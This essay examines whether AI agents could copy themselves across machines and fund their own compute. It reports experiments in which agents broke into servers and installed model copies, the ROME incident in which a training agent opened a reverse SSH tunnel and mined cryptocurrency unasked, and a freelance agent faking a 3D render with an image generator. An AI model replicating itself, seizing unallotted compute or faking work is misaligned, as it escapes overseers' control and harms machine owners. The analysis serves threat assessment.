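Air and colleagues at Palisade Research gave an agent one prompt, which told it to get into a named server, find login details there, and install a full copy of a model and harness. No human helped after that. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments and tracked each through eight milestones, from finding the web application on the target to getting a reply from the new copy.

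The headline figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which is the right choice for measuring capability. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19% of the remaining runs and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, but it was installing Qwen's weights, not its own. Two other calculations based on the raw counts are included below.

| Model | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies, all runs | Working copies once the agent controlled the target |
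|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) | 29 of 35 (83%) |

The Claude models released before Opus 4.6 got into the target every time they tried, but failed afterwards, when they had to move a very large file and get an unfamiliar inference server running. Opus 4.6 came out nine months after Opus 4, and nearly all of its improvement was in those later steps. This matters because an AI copying itself as profitable software would already have legitimate access, so only the installation would remain.

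The smaller Qwen model's lead over the larger one is uncertain. There were so few runs that the statistical ranges overlap (roughly 22% to 47% for the smaller model and 10% to 33% for the larger), and the two models used different harnesses. Air and colleagues attribute many of the failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room in their working memory, both of which better ordinary software could fix.

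A low success rate doesn't protect anyone if the agent can easily try again. An agent that succeeds 19% of the time and can make ten independent attempts has an 88% chance of making at least one working copy. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a fault that stops one attempt may also stop the next, and each failure gives the machine's owner another chance to notice.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four GPU machines from three providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one. It broke into the American machine and installed itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy to the Indian one. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment. It showed that a chain of copies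 is possible, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often a chain would work. In the team's container tests, the larger Qwen model completed the second step in 9% of runs and the third in 6%, again excluding refusals.

The targets were easy because the researchers gave each web application a single simple weakness and none of the firewalls, rate limits or intrusion detection that a company would normally have. Each application also stored the login details for the machine it ran on, which real websites rarely do. The prompt named the target, and every target had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers that have GPUs and can be reached from the internet. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would also look suspicious, according to security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication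 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, and the agent in the Palisade tests wouldn't have known whether anyone was monitoring it.

Guan and colleagues used a more varied network, with Linux, Windows and household devices, and let their worm choose how to break into each machine. The worm ran on an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU, and it reached half the network in about five days. This is slow for a worm, because each new machine took hundreds of calls to the model. Any machine on the network could reach any other, which the researchers call a worst case. They gave the worm no means of hiding.

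### Copies on cheap household devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a paper by two Anthropic researchers, suggests that small models may be months away from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Defenders would find it harder to know where to look for these copies than for copies that needed a data-centre GPU.

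Several experiments have tested parts of how an AI system could copy itself, but none shows the whole process. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. This is impressive, since many human programmers struggle to set up a model on an unfamiliar device. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Qwen3.5-9B installed Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen therefore didn't copy itself, but the two models are about the same size, so a device that can run one could probably run the other.

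Another experiment tested whether cheap hardware could run a more capable model at all. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model. Humans installed the model, and it worked, running at 0.39 tokens a second according to the Chinese account.

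In the test that came closest to full replication, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. It again installed Llama 3.1 8B on them rather than a copy of itself. The smaller open-weight models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could manage individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, so they couldn't yet do the whole job. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That is a projection, but the improvement in Palisade's results over nine months makes it hard to dismiss.

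The researchers expect such a replicator to double its numbers in a matter of days, and rough arithmetic shows why it would take that long. If taking over one new device requires 300 calls to the model, in line with Guan and colleagues' "hundreds", and the model writes 500 tokens each time, the 15 TV boxes would need nearly four and a half days to generate the 150,000 tokens. Hijacked devices would also supply little computing power. The Chinese article relays an estimate that two million of them, about the peak size of a real network of hijacked gadgets called Kimwolf, would together supply as much inference as 40 H100 data-centre GPUs. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, 40 of those GPUs would cost $100 to $160 an hour, so an agent with a modest income would have little reason to hijack two million devices.

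In one test, when an attempt to set up a model failed or got stuck, the software started a fresh copy and gave it the previous copy's notes. The success rate on this task rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights. Because the notes vary and later copies inherit them, successive copies can get better at their work even when their weights are identical. This applies to every kind of copying. Help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no difference, apparently because the small model couldn't produce useful questions.

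Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, complained on X that Anthropic had "engineered" its test to succeed and still hadn't shown what it claimed in its headline, as Nolan reports. He noted that the researchers' own software launched the agents, which had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed.

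Kurtzer is right that this doesn't show a small model breaking into computers across the internet. But his point about passwords is weaker against the open version of the scenario, because a host who installs the program on purpose has already given it access.

### Renting a machine, or being invited onto one

The Fudan experiment comes closest to testing whether an AI agent could rent a machine, though the researchers didn't present it that way. They modelled their login service on Google's cloud platform. The agent exchanged its credentials for a token, which it used to request a new machine. The experiment left out the commercial side of renting, because the agent already had an account and the machine was free.

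The last column of the Palisade table shows that once Opus 4.6 controlled a machine, it produced a working copy 83% of the time, compared with 57% for Qwen3.6-27B. These rates are a rough guide to installation on a rented server, which should be easier than on a hacked one because the customer can choose a machine with the right GPU, pick an image with the software already installed, and try again without setting off alarms. On this evidence, getting an account and paying the bill are now more likely than installation to stop an open-weight agent from setting itself up on a second rented server.

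*Personality Self-Replicators* lists some ways that agents could avoid paying for their own hosting, at least for a while. Agents that copy only their instructions can use several hosting companies' free tiers, or a credit card number the user has already given them. The essay also mentions Moltbunker, a project that promised to let agents start and manage copies across a network with no central gatekeeper. It calls Moltbunker a likely cryptocurrency scam, but predicts that someone could build a working version within about a year.

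Copying is technically even easier when the host is willing. The host downloads the program, runs an installation command and fixes whatever goes wrong, so the agent may not need any ability to replicate. When the essay appeared, OpenClaw had about 51,000 forks, or separate copies of its code on the GitHub website. People made them to use or change the software, so they aren't examples of an AI escaping. But a program that people keep choosing to install can spread further than any of the worms in these experiments, and with a much less capable model.

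The essay proposes testing whether an agent, given a hosting service, could open an account, fund it, get itself running there and stay active for, say, a week. This test would fit the scenario better than any of the break-ins, because the Palisade, Fudan, Toronto and Anthropic agents never had to pay for a machine, and their researchers supplied the network, the targets and the first computer.

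## Whether cryptocurrency mining could pay for an AI

An AI that had to pay for its own machine would need an income it could collect without a person's help. Mining seems suitable because it requires no customers or bank account, and the currency's network sends coins to whatever wallet is set in the mining software. But the AI would have to compete with everyone else who has a suitable computer.

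### How mining earns money

A cryptocurrency's ledger grows one block of transactions at a time. To add the next block to Bitcoin's ledger, miners repeatedly run its contents through a mathematical function called SHA-256, changing a number each time, until one of them gets a result below a set threshold. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a miner with 1% of the network's guessing speed wins about 1% of the blocks. The winner gets newly issued coins and the block's transaction fees. When more miners join, the software lowers the threshold so that blocks keep arriving at about the same rate.

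A miner's daily income is therefore its share of the network's speed, multiplied by the number of coins the network issues in a day and the price of a coin. Pearl, a currency launched in April 2026, is a convenient example because people mine it on GPUs. MiningBoard's *Pearl Mining Hardware* recorded a network speed of 29.14 million trillion operations a second and a reward of 2,650 coins every 194 seconds, or about 1.18 million coins a day. An RTX 5090, a top gaming card, performs roughly 305 trillion operations a second, according to MiningBoard. That is about 1/95,500 of the network's speed, so the card earns about 12.4 coins a day. At 56 cents a coin, that is $6.91, of which $1.20 pays for electricity.

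Working alone, that card would win a block only about once every seven months. Most miners join a pool, which combines their work and shares out the coins for a fee. In *Pearl (PRL)*, an article for the mining company Luxor, Philpot put the official Pearl pool's fee at 20%, though other pools charged less.

Bitcoin is no longer worth mining on a GPU. Its hash function, SHA-256, never changes, so manufacturers make chips, called ASICs, that compute only that function and get far more guesses out of each unit of electricity. According to CoinCalculators' *Crypto Mining Profit Calculator*, ASIC miners mostly compute SHA-256 and Scrypt, the function that Litecoin and Dogecoin use. An ASIC can't run a language model, so an AI that rented one would still need a GPU to run on. Some smaller currencies, such as Ravencoin and Ergo, use other calculations that still suit GPUs. But GPU miners lost their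 best currency in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining. According to *GPU Mining is Dead. GPU Hosting is the Future*, a blog post from a GPU rental marketplace, the remaining coins bring in a fraction of what Ethereum did.

Competition keeps the income low. Suppose a network pays out $1,000 a day among 1,000 identical machines, and each machine uses 50 cents of electricity. Each earns $1 and makes a profit, which attracts more machines. The network still pays out $1,000, so once there are 2,000 machines, each earns only enough to cover its electricity. After that, only miners with cheaper power or better chips make a profit. In MiningBoard figures that don't count Pearl, an RTX 4090, the previous top gaming card, earned 80 cents a day from its best coin and used 73 cents of electricity. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour instead of 10, it would have lost money.

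### Mining on a rented machine

Of the 293 models in MiningBoard's *GPU Mining vs AI Rental*, the most profitable for mining is the H100 NVL, a data-centre GPU. In November 2026 it made $12.66 a day after electricity. A renter doesn't pay for electricity separately, so the rent should be compared with mining income before electricity, which was roughly $13.60 a day.

Air and colleagues give the rent of an A100, the card on which their smaller Qwen models ran, as $1 to $2 an hour. Prices were still in that range in November 2026, when Thunder Compute listed its own A100 at $1.09 and a competitor's at $2.00. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gave a median of $1.60 for a group of cards that includes the A100 and H100. Air and colleagues' range for two H100s starts at $5 an hour, or $2.50 each. The table assumes that an A100 mines as well as the best card on the market and that the AI never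 interrupts the mining to think, and both assumptions favor the AI.

| Machine | Mining income per day | Cost per day | Result per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 rented at $1.09 an hour | at most $13.60 | $26.16 | loses at least $12.56 |
| A100 rented at $2 an hour | at most $13.60 | $48.00 | loses at least $34.40 |
| H100 rented at $2.50 an hour | $13.60 | $60.00 | loses $46.40 |
| RTX 4090 belonging to the host | $4.10 | $0.73 (electricity) | earns $3.37 |
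| H100 that the AI has broken into | $13.60 | nothing | earns $13.60 |

Renting more GPUs would only multiply the loss. The loss isn't due only to November's prices, because the owner of a GPU can also mine on it and would stop renting it out if mining paid more than the rent.

Mining income can rise well above GPU rent for a few weeks, as it did in May 2026. After the AI cloud company Together AI announced a partnership with Pearl, an RTX 5090 could earn $33.80 a day, and Philpot describes miners renting such cards for well under a dollar an hour and keeping the difference. Philpot also reports that the card's income had fallen to $17.19 a day within weeks. Meanwhile, researchers whose work was covered by Tom's Hardware attributed a 38% rise in budget GPU rents on one large marketplace to Pearl mining. A miner who started out paying 50 cents an hour would have made $21.80 a day at the peak.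 If that rent also rose by 38%, the profit after the fall in income would have been 63 cents a day.

An alert agent could have made money from this. If it had rented ten cards early and cleared an average of $10 a day on each for three weeks, it would have made $2,100, enough to rent the cheapest A100 for about 80 days. That is the best case for mining as an income on rented machines, and the agent would have to notice the next such coin before thousands of people with the same idea. It would also need money up front to rent the cards, and somewhere to sell the coins. Pearl traded only on minor exchanges with few buyers, so a large seller could have pushed the price down. Mike San Miguel, who sells GPU capacity at Luxor, expected most of the activity to come in the first two or three months.

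### Why a host would run the miner alone

A host who already owns the machine pays only for electricity, so mining can make a small profit. In the open version of the scenario, that profit is supposed to persuade people to keep the AI running. However, mining doesn't require intelligence, so the host can run the mining software without the AI.

Suppose mining alone brings in *m* dollars a day and the AI uses a fraction *a* of the machine's time. The host then earns (1 − *a*) × *m* from mining, plus whatever value the AI adds. The electricity bill stays about the same, so the host does better with the AI only if it adds more than *a* × *m*. On an RTX 4090 that earns $4.10 a day before electricity, an AI that used a fifth of the card's time would have to add more than 82 cents a day.

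That isn't much, but it's hard to see how the AI would add it by mining. It could watch coin prices and switch to the most profitable coin, but simple software can do that too. According to MiningBoard, the program that the rental marketplace Vast.ai gives its hosts can start mining automatically when no customer is using the card. A cleverer AI might spot better coins, but one AI could advise a thousand miners, and 999 of them would have no reason to keep a copy on their own machines. An AI that thought for only ten minutes a day would cost its host about 3 cents in lost mining, but the host could get the same ten minutes of advice from any chatbot.

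Mining is also rarely the best use of a card that can run a good model. In MiningBoard's November figures, an RTX 4090 earned $8.39 a day when rented out for AI work, and an H100 NVL earned $50.98. The B200, a newer data-centre card, earned $150.64 a day in rent but would have lost $1.90 a day mining, because the coins didn't cover the electricity. MiningBoard carries sign-up links for rental marketplaces, and estimates of rental income vary a lot. Earlier in the year, *GPU Mining is Dead. GPU Hosting is the Future* put the RTX 4090's rental income at only $1.50 to $3.00 a day. That was still several times the post's estimate for mining Kaspa, another of the smaller coins, with the same card.

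A customer who rents a card gets all of it, so the host can't mine or run the AI on it during the rental. A host who could rent out the card therefore has reason to keep the AI only if the AI and the miner together earn more than the rent. If the AI uses a fifth of the card, the miner earns about $3.30 a day on the RTX 4090, and the AI must add roughly $5 a day. On the H100 NVL, the AI must add about $40 a day.

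Mining still earns more than renting out the card on many older models. Renting paid more on 105 of MiningBoard's 293 models, and most of the others are old, made by AMD, or short of memory. Cards with less than 8 gigabytes are too small for modern AI jobs, which is a large part of why mining is their most profitable use. Their small memory also makes them poorly suited to running the AI itself. Air and colleagues ran their 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a card with ten times as much memory.

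Pearl can reward a GPU for running an AI, so a host may lose less by keeping one. Its miners multiply large matrices, which is also most of what a language model does. Philpot explains that the software can extract proof of mining from real inference with very little extra work. If running the AI still earns half the usual mining income, the host's loss from keeping it falls from 82 cents to 41.

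The saving would probably be smaller in practice. An agent that writes one piece of text at a time spends much of its time waiting for the GPU's memory, and does far fewer multiplications than a miner running at full capacity. Even if a rented H100 lost no mining time, mining would cover only $13.60 of its $60 rent, or 23%. Together AI's offer suggests a similar saving. In May it priced one model more than 25% below the usual rate, with the expected value of the Pearl coins making up the difference. A discount of a quarter would help an AI that was already close to covering its costs, but it wouldn't support one with no other income.

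Pearl's design let people mine and run an AI model at the same time, but most who joined the rush ran only the miner. Researchers covered by Tom's Hardware estimated that the network was equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090 cards using 112 megawatts, all of it spent multiplying random matrices, which produced no useful AI output.

### Mining on a stolen machine

Cryptojacking avoids the break-even problem because the victim pays the costs, so almost any amount of coins is a profit. But the victim loses much more than the hijacker earns. Based on MiningBoard's figures for what owners could earn by renting out their cards, each dollar mined on a hijacked H100 NVL costs its owner about $4. For an RTX 4090 before Pearl, the loss was about $11 per dollar mined. A B200 that draws a kilowatt would mine about 50 cents of coins a day, while its owner would lose $150 in rent.

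If the AI starts new machines on a hacked cloud account, the victim is billed the full rental price. Ten H100s running for a weekend at $2.50 an hour each would cost the account holder $1,200 and earn the AI about $270 from mining.

Hijacked household gadgets would earn even less. According to the earlier estimate, two million of them could run as much inference as 40 H100s. If the same ratio held for mining, the whole network would make about $540 a day, or less than a tenth of a cent per device. An AI would need about 100,000 gadgets to rent one A100 at the lowest price.

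In principle, an AI could pay for a rented GPU by mining on stolen data-centre GPUs. Two stolen H100s would earn enough to rent the cheapest A100, with about a dollar a day left over. But the owners would eventually notice, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. If each stolen GPU lasted ten days, the AI would need about 73 successful break-ins a year to keep renting one A100, and servers with suitable GPUs are hard to find.

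An AI that can break into an H100 would usually do better to run on it than to mine with it. Mining would also make the AI easier to catch. Suppose it could expect to stay on a stolen H100 for ten days without mining and seven days with it. Mining would earn it $95 but lose it three days of computing, which would cost $180 to rent. Mining would be worthwhile only if it shortened the stay by less than about two days, or if the AI had stolen more machines than it could use. Ordinary criminals don't face this choice, because they don't need the machine for anything else.

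### The ROME incident

The best-known case of an AI mining cryptocurrency without permission involved ROME, a coding agent with 30 billion parameters. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the incident in a section about safety data.

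Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from a research team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to explore the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in from outside or a badly configured server, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

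The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and they found in the logs that the agent had started the commands responsible. In one case it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address. Because this kind of connection is made from the inside, an outside computer can use it to send commands past a firewall that would block a direct connection. The team also found that GPUs meant for training had been mining cryptocurrency, which slowed the training and raised its costs.

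The agent had not been told to create a tunnel or mine cryptocurrency, and it didn't need to do either to complete its tasks. The researchers describe the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. They responded by building training tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of an agent handling them safely.

In their account of the incident, the team doesn't give a sum earned or name a coin or wallet. They don't report that the agent copied itself or was trying to survive. They also don't quote the commands, so it is hard for anyone outside the team to judge what the agent was doing. It might have been pursuing a plan, or it might have run mining software it came across during a task.

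Several news reports claimed more than the researchers did. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* called the mining a "side hustle", but the researchers don't describe the agent leaving their servers or having its own money. TechRadar's *This AI model wasn’t told to mine crypto* said the agent was trying to smuggle computing resources to an external server. The researchers report the tunnel and the mining separately and don't say that one served the other. Oramas (2026) wrote in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* that ROME had apparently worked out that more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks, but the researchers don't attribute this reasoning to it.

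Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the case to instrumental convergence. The team's use of the word "instrumental" supports this reading, but its use of "side effects" suggests otherwise. Mined coins would be a means to an end only if the agent could spend them on something that raised its score, and the team doesn't report that it could. The incident is good evidence that training can produce an agent that takes over computing power it wasn't given, but much weaker evidence that the agent wanted an income.

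Mining would also have earned very little. ROME was trained before Pearl existed, when a good gaming card made about 80 cents a day. At that rate, the agent would have made $80 if it had taken over 100 GPUs and mined for a full day. Renting the same computing time at Sarı's median rate would have cost $3,840.

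## Whether an AI could earn enough by other work

Cryptocurrency mining uses only an AI's hardware. Freelance jobs, shops, publishing and trading would also use its abilities, which most GPU owners can't match on their own.

### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that works without real-time supervision, manages its own money and compute, moves or copies itself so that no single party can easily switch it off, and adapts when conditions change. They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages.

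| Level | What the agent can do | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with accounts and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its logins |
| 2 | Hold money and cover its own costs | The host closes its machine or account, whatever its balance |
| 3 | Start new copies faster than others shut them down | Platforms or markets change and it can't adjust |
| 4 | Revise its own strategies, tools and code | No single party can easily stop it |

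An agent can have an ability from a higher level without reaching a lower one. In Air and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen agent copied itself from Canada to India, which is part of level 3. It did not reach level 2, because the researchers paid for all four machines.

A wallet alone isn't enough for level 2 either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet only automates payments, so that an agent can trade or pay a bill without a person's approval. It disputes the claim, often made by companies that sell wallets for agents, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The wallet doesn't make the agent more intelligent, and an administrator can still shut down the agent's server.

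### The break-even condition

An agent reaches level 2 when it meets the break-even condition, which Qu and colleagues write as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>

*R* is the agent's income over some period, such as a day or a week, and E[*R*] is its average expected value. The costs on the right are:

- inference, whether the agent pays a company for each model call or rents its own GPU
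- outside tools and paid services
- servers and storage
- transaction fees on payments
- the inference and service calls that it wastes on failed attempts

Whether an agent earns enough depends on the period over which its income and costs are compared. An agent that costs $24 a day to run and earns $170 every Monday covers its costs over a week, with $2 to spare. But it needs savings to get through its first six days, or its host will close the account before the money arrives.

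Transaction fees can rule out very small jobs. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that card processors typically charge 30 cents plus a percentage, so fees would take more than 60% of the payment for a 50-cent job. Some cryptocurrency networks charge a fraction of a cent, which is one reason Xu expects agents to use them.

Running costs can be low. Qu and colleagues cite the AI company MiniMax, which reported that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. An agent running all day at that rate must earn $24 a day after fees and failures to break even. Suppose that each job takes an hour, that customers pay only for work they accept, and, generously, that the $1 an hour covers every cost in the formula except a marketplace's 10% commission.

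| Share of jobs accepted | Accepted jobs a day | Lowest price that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | $1.11 |
| 50% | 12 | $2.22 |
| 25% | 6 | $4.44 |
| 10% | 2.4 | $11.11 |
| 2.5% | 0.6 | $44.44 |

Halving the success rate doubles the price the agent must charge. The prices in the last column are also for an agent that always has another job waiting. If it finds work for only eight hours a day but pays for all 24, those prices triple.

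Few tests measure both what an AI earns and what it spends. Qu and colleagues complain that benchmarks usually record whether an agent finished a task but not how much it spent.

### Freelance work

The best evidence on freelance income comes from the Remote Labor Index (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which measures how much real remote work AI agents can complete. Its 240 projects, which include 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analysis, come from experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project was worth $632.60 and the median $200. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and count the agent's as a success if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

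The best agent in 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in the summer of 2026. By 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 was at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, according to Anthropic figures reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

The index's testers also capped how much an agent could spend on each project, which allows a rough estimate of profit. The expected pay below is the success rate multiplied by the average project value.

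| Agent | Success rate | Expected pay per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

If Fable 5.2 also spent $150 a project, it would keep $111 of its expected pay of $261. A year earlier, no agent had come close to a surplus. The caps overstate the costs, since the Center for AI Safety set them high enough for most projects to finish below them. But the calculation assumes that an agent succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. On the median project, worth $200, Fable 5.2 could expect only $83 in pay. Some projects also came with a rented A100 for up to 24 hours, which would add up to $38 to the cost at the median rent given earlier.

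An agent supporting itself could be more selective about its work than the benchmark allows. Scale Labs found that the early successes were mostly in audio work, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval, so an agent could bid only for those jobs. It could also look for long projects, which usually pay more. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer.

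But an agent can only be choosy if it knows when its work is good enough, and current models are bad at judging this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened each piece of work and decided whether a client would accept it. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25%. If an agent had relied on this judge, clients would have rejected about two of every three projects it delivered. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D.

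The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do to get paid. It gives the agent a complete brief and all the files, and it excludes projects that need direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks in such benchmarks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can do a whole job. Epoch AI then tried models on its own work, from graphic design to planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. An employer can fix work that misses some requirements, but a client who has paid a stranger for a finished product may ask for a refund.

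None of the models in the November comparison is open-weight, so an agent that earned money with Fable 5.2 would still depend on Anthropic to avoid being shut down. An open-weight agent would avoid this dependence, but it would have to find clients who will pay for work that a downloadable model can do.

### Shops, publishing and trading

To run a business, an agent must keep making sensible decisions for weeks. Vending-Bench tests this with a simulated vending-machine company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model did best at "high" effort, not "max". More reasoning uses more compute, so the extra thinking at "max" would have raised the agent's costs without raising its income.

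In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic also had a Claude model run a real shop, a small one in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts and it sold some goods below cost. A second phase, with newer models and better business software, went better, though people still had to stock the shelves.

Publishing requires no stock or negotiation. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. That is about 10 cents a post, or $1.19 an hour. If the agent cost $1 an hour to run, it would have made a profit of about $32. This figure supports the scenario more than any other, because junk blog posts take very little skill to write. But it comes from one person's LinkedIn post about a single week, and the income depended on a platform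 that could stop paying.

Trading appeals to people who build agents because the market is always open and no customer has to like the product, but it requires capital. An agent that costs $24 a day must make $8,760 a year to keep running. Alpha Arena, a live contest in which language models trade cryptocurrency, had $42,400 under management in November 2025. A single agent with all that money would have needed a return of 21% a year to cover its costs. With $219,000, it would need only 4%, which requires no talent for trading. Gifts from sympathetic people could supply such a sum, but most agents would start with far less.

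Language models have not been very good at trading so far. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) cites a test in which most models did no better than buying the same large American stocks and holding them for four months. Developers of ElizaOS, a popular framework for trading agents, told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. If an agent's wallet is public, rivals can also watch its trades and get in ahead of the next one.

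Yu and colleagues, whose affiliations include the blockchain research initiative IC3, also studied what "AI agents" in cryptocurrency do. From more than 1,900 projects labeled as AI, they chose ten investment projects to examine closely. Only three actively traded pooled money. Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but even for those, the researchers couldn't tell whether the software had made the trades or a person had signed them by hand. The developers they interviewed said that genuinely autonomous trading was rare.

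They then examined the treasuries of 11 projects, the funds that the agents supposedly manage. Together the treasuries had a net gain of $34.3 million, mostly unrealized. The 925,323 wallets that held the projects' own tokens had lost a combined $191.7 million, and the tokens had fallen 93% on average from their peaks. A treasury's gain doesn't show that its agent traded well, since many treasuries held obscure tokens whose prices had jumped during a craze.

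These projects earned more dependable income by selling tokens to the public. Qu and colleagues find that most agents with their own wallets rely on issuing joke currencies called memecoins. This can raise a lot of money quickly, but only while people want to buy. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 there was still no industry-wide measure of how well agents trade, and companies mostly chose which figures to release.

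### The OpenLife agents

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) put six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June, and let them look for their own income. The researchers built the agents on OpenClaw and added long-term memory, a process that suggested what to do next, and another that wrote missing tools. Every model call reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead.

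OpenClaw's standard prompt included an instruction to agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The researchers removed that instruction in late April and told the agents they were artificial life living in the real world. The agents ran on several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on a local machine.

The starting balance of $600 ran out before any agent had earned enough to keep running. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent named sami had written and published six days earlier.

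At first the software woke sami every five minutes, even at night. Each waking cost a few cents, and sami wasted most of the daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. Lengthening the interval fixed this, but the agents still had trouble selling anything. Their mass posting attracted little interest, and one reader dismissed it as "slop". One marketplace for odd jobs turned out to be a scam. Websites also required phone numbers and tests that only humans are supposed to pass.

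Masumori and colleagues attribute the agents' low earnings both to a lack of opportunities and to the agents themselves. A model that competently solves problems it is given was much worse at finding problems worth solving. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this skill, which helps explain how models can score well on it while similar agents earn almost nothing.

The result probably understates what an agent could earn if it cared only about money. One OpenLife agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another made animations from text characters. Fable 5.2 is also much more capable than the models in the experiment. But the researchers opened accounts for the agents, repaired their failures and built features they asked for, and a covert agent would not have that help.

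Wang, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, lists 77 tools and five layers of memory for Conway Research's Automaton, but these features don't measure how much it earns.

### Why useful work may not leave a surplus

Suppose a job takes 50 cents of compute and human freelancers charge $20 for it. The first agent to offer the service could charge $15 and keep $14.50. But anyone running the same model could do the job, so competitors would undercut each other until the price was close to 50 cents. If clients rejected half the work, each accepted job would take $1 of compute, and the price would settle near $1. Mining profits disappear in the same way when more miners join.

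Cheaper computing doesn't prevent this, because it lowers everyone's costs at once. According to Stanford figures cited in *Burning the Bridge* (2026), the price of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. The cost of a job that needed 100,000 tokens therefore fell from $2 to less than a cent. An agent that kept charging $2 would have lost its customers to a cheaper agent, or to a chatbot they could use themselves.

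An independent agent would often have higher costs than a company selling the same work. A company can keep its GPUs busy with many customers at once, and it has a bank account and a reputation. If a job costs the company 50 cents and the agent 60, the agent loses 10 cents on every job when it matches a price of 50 cents. David Bailey made the same objection to cars that own themselves.

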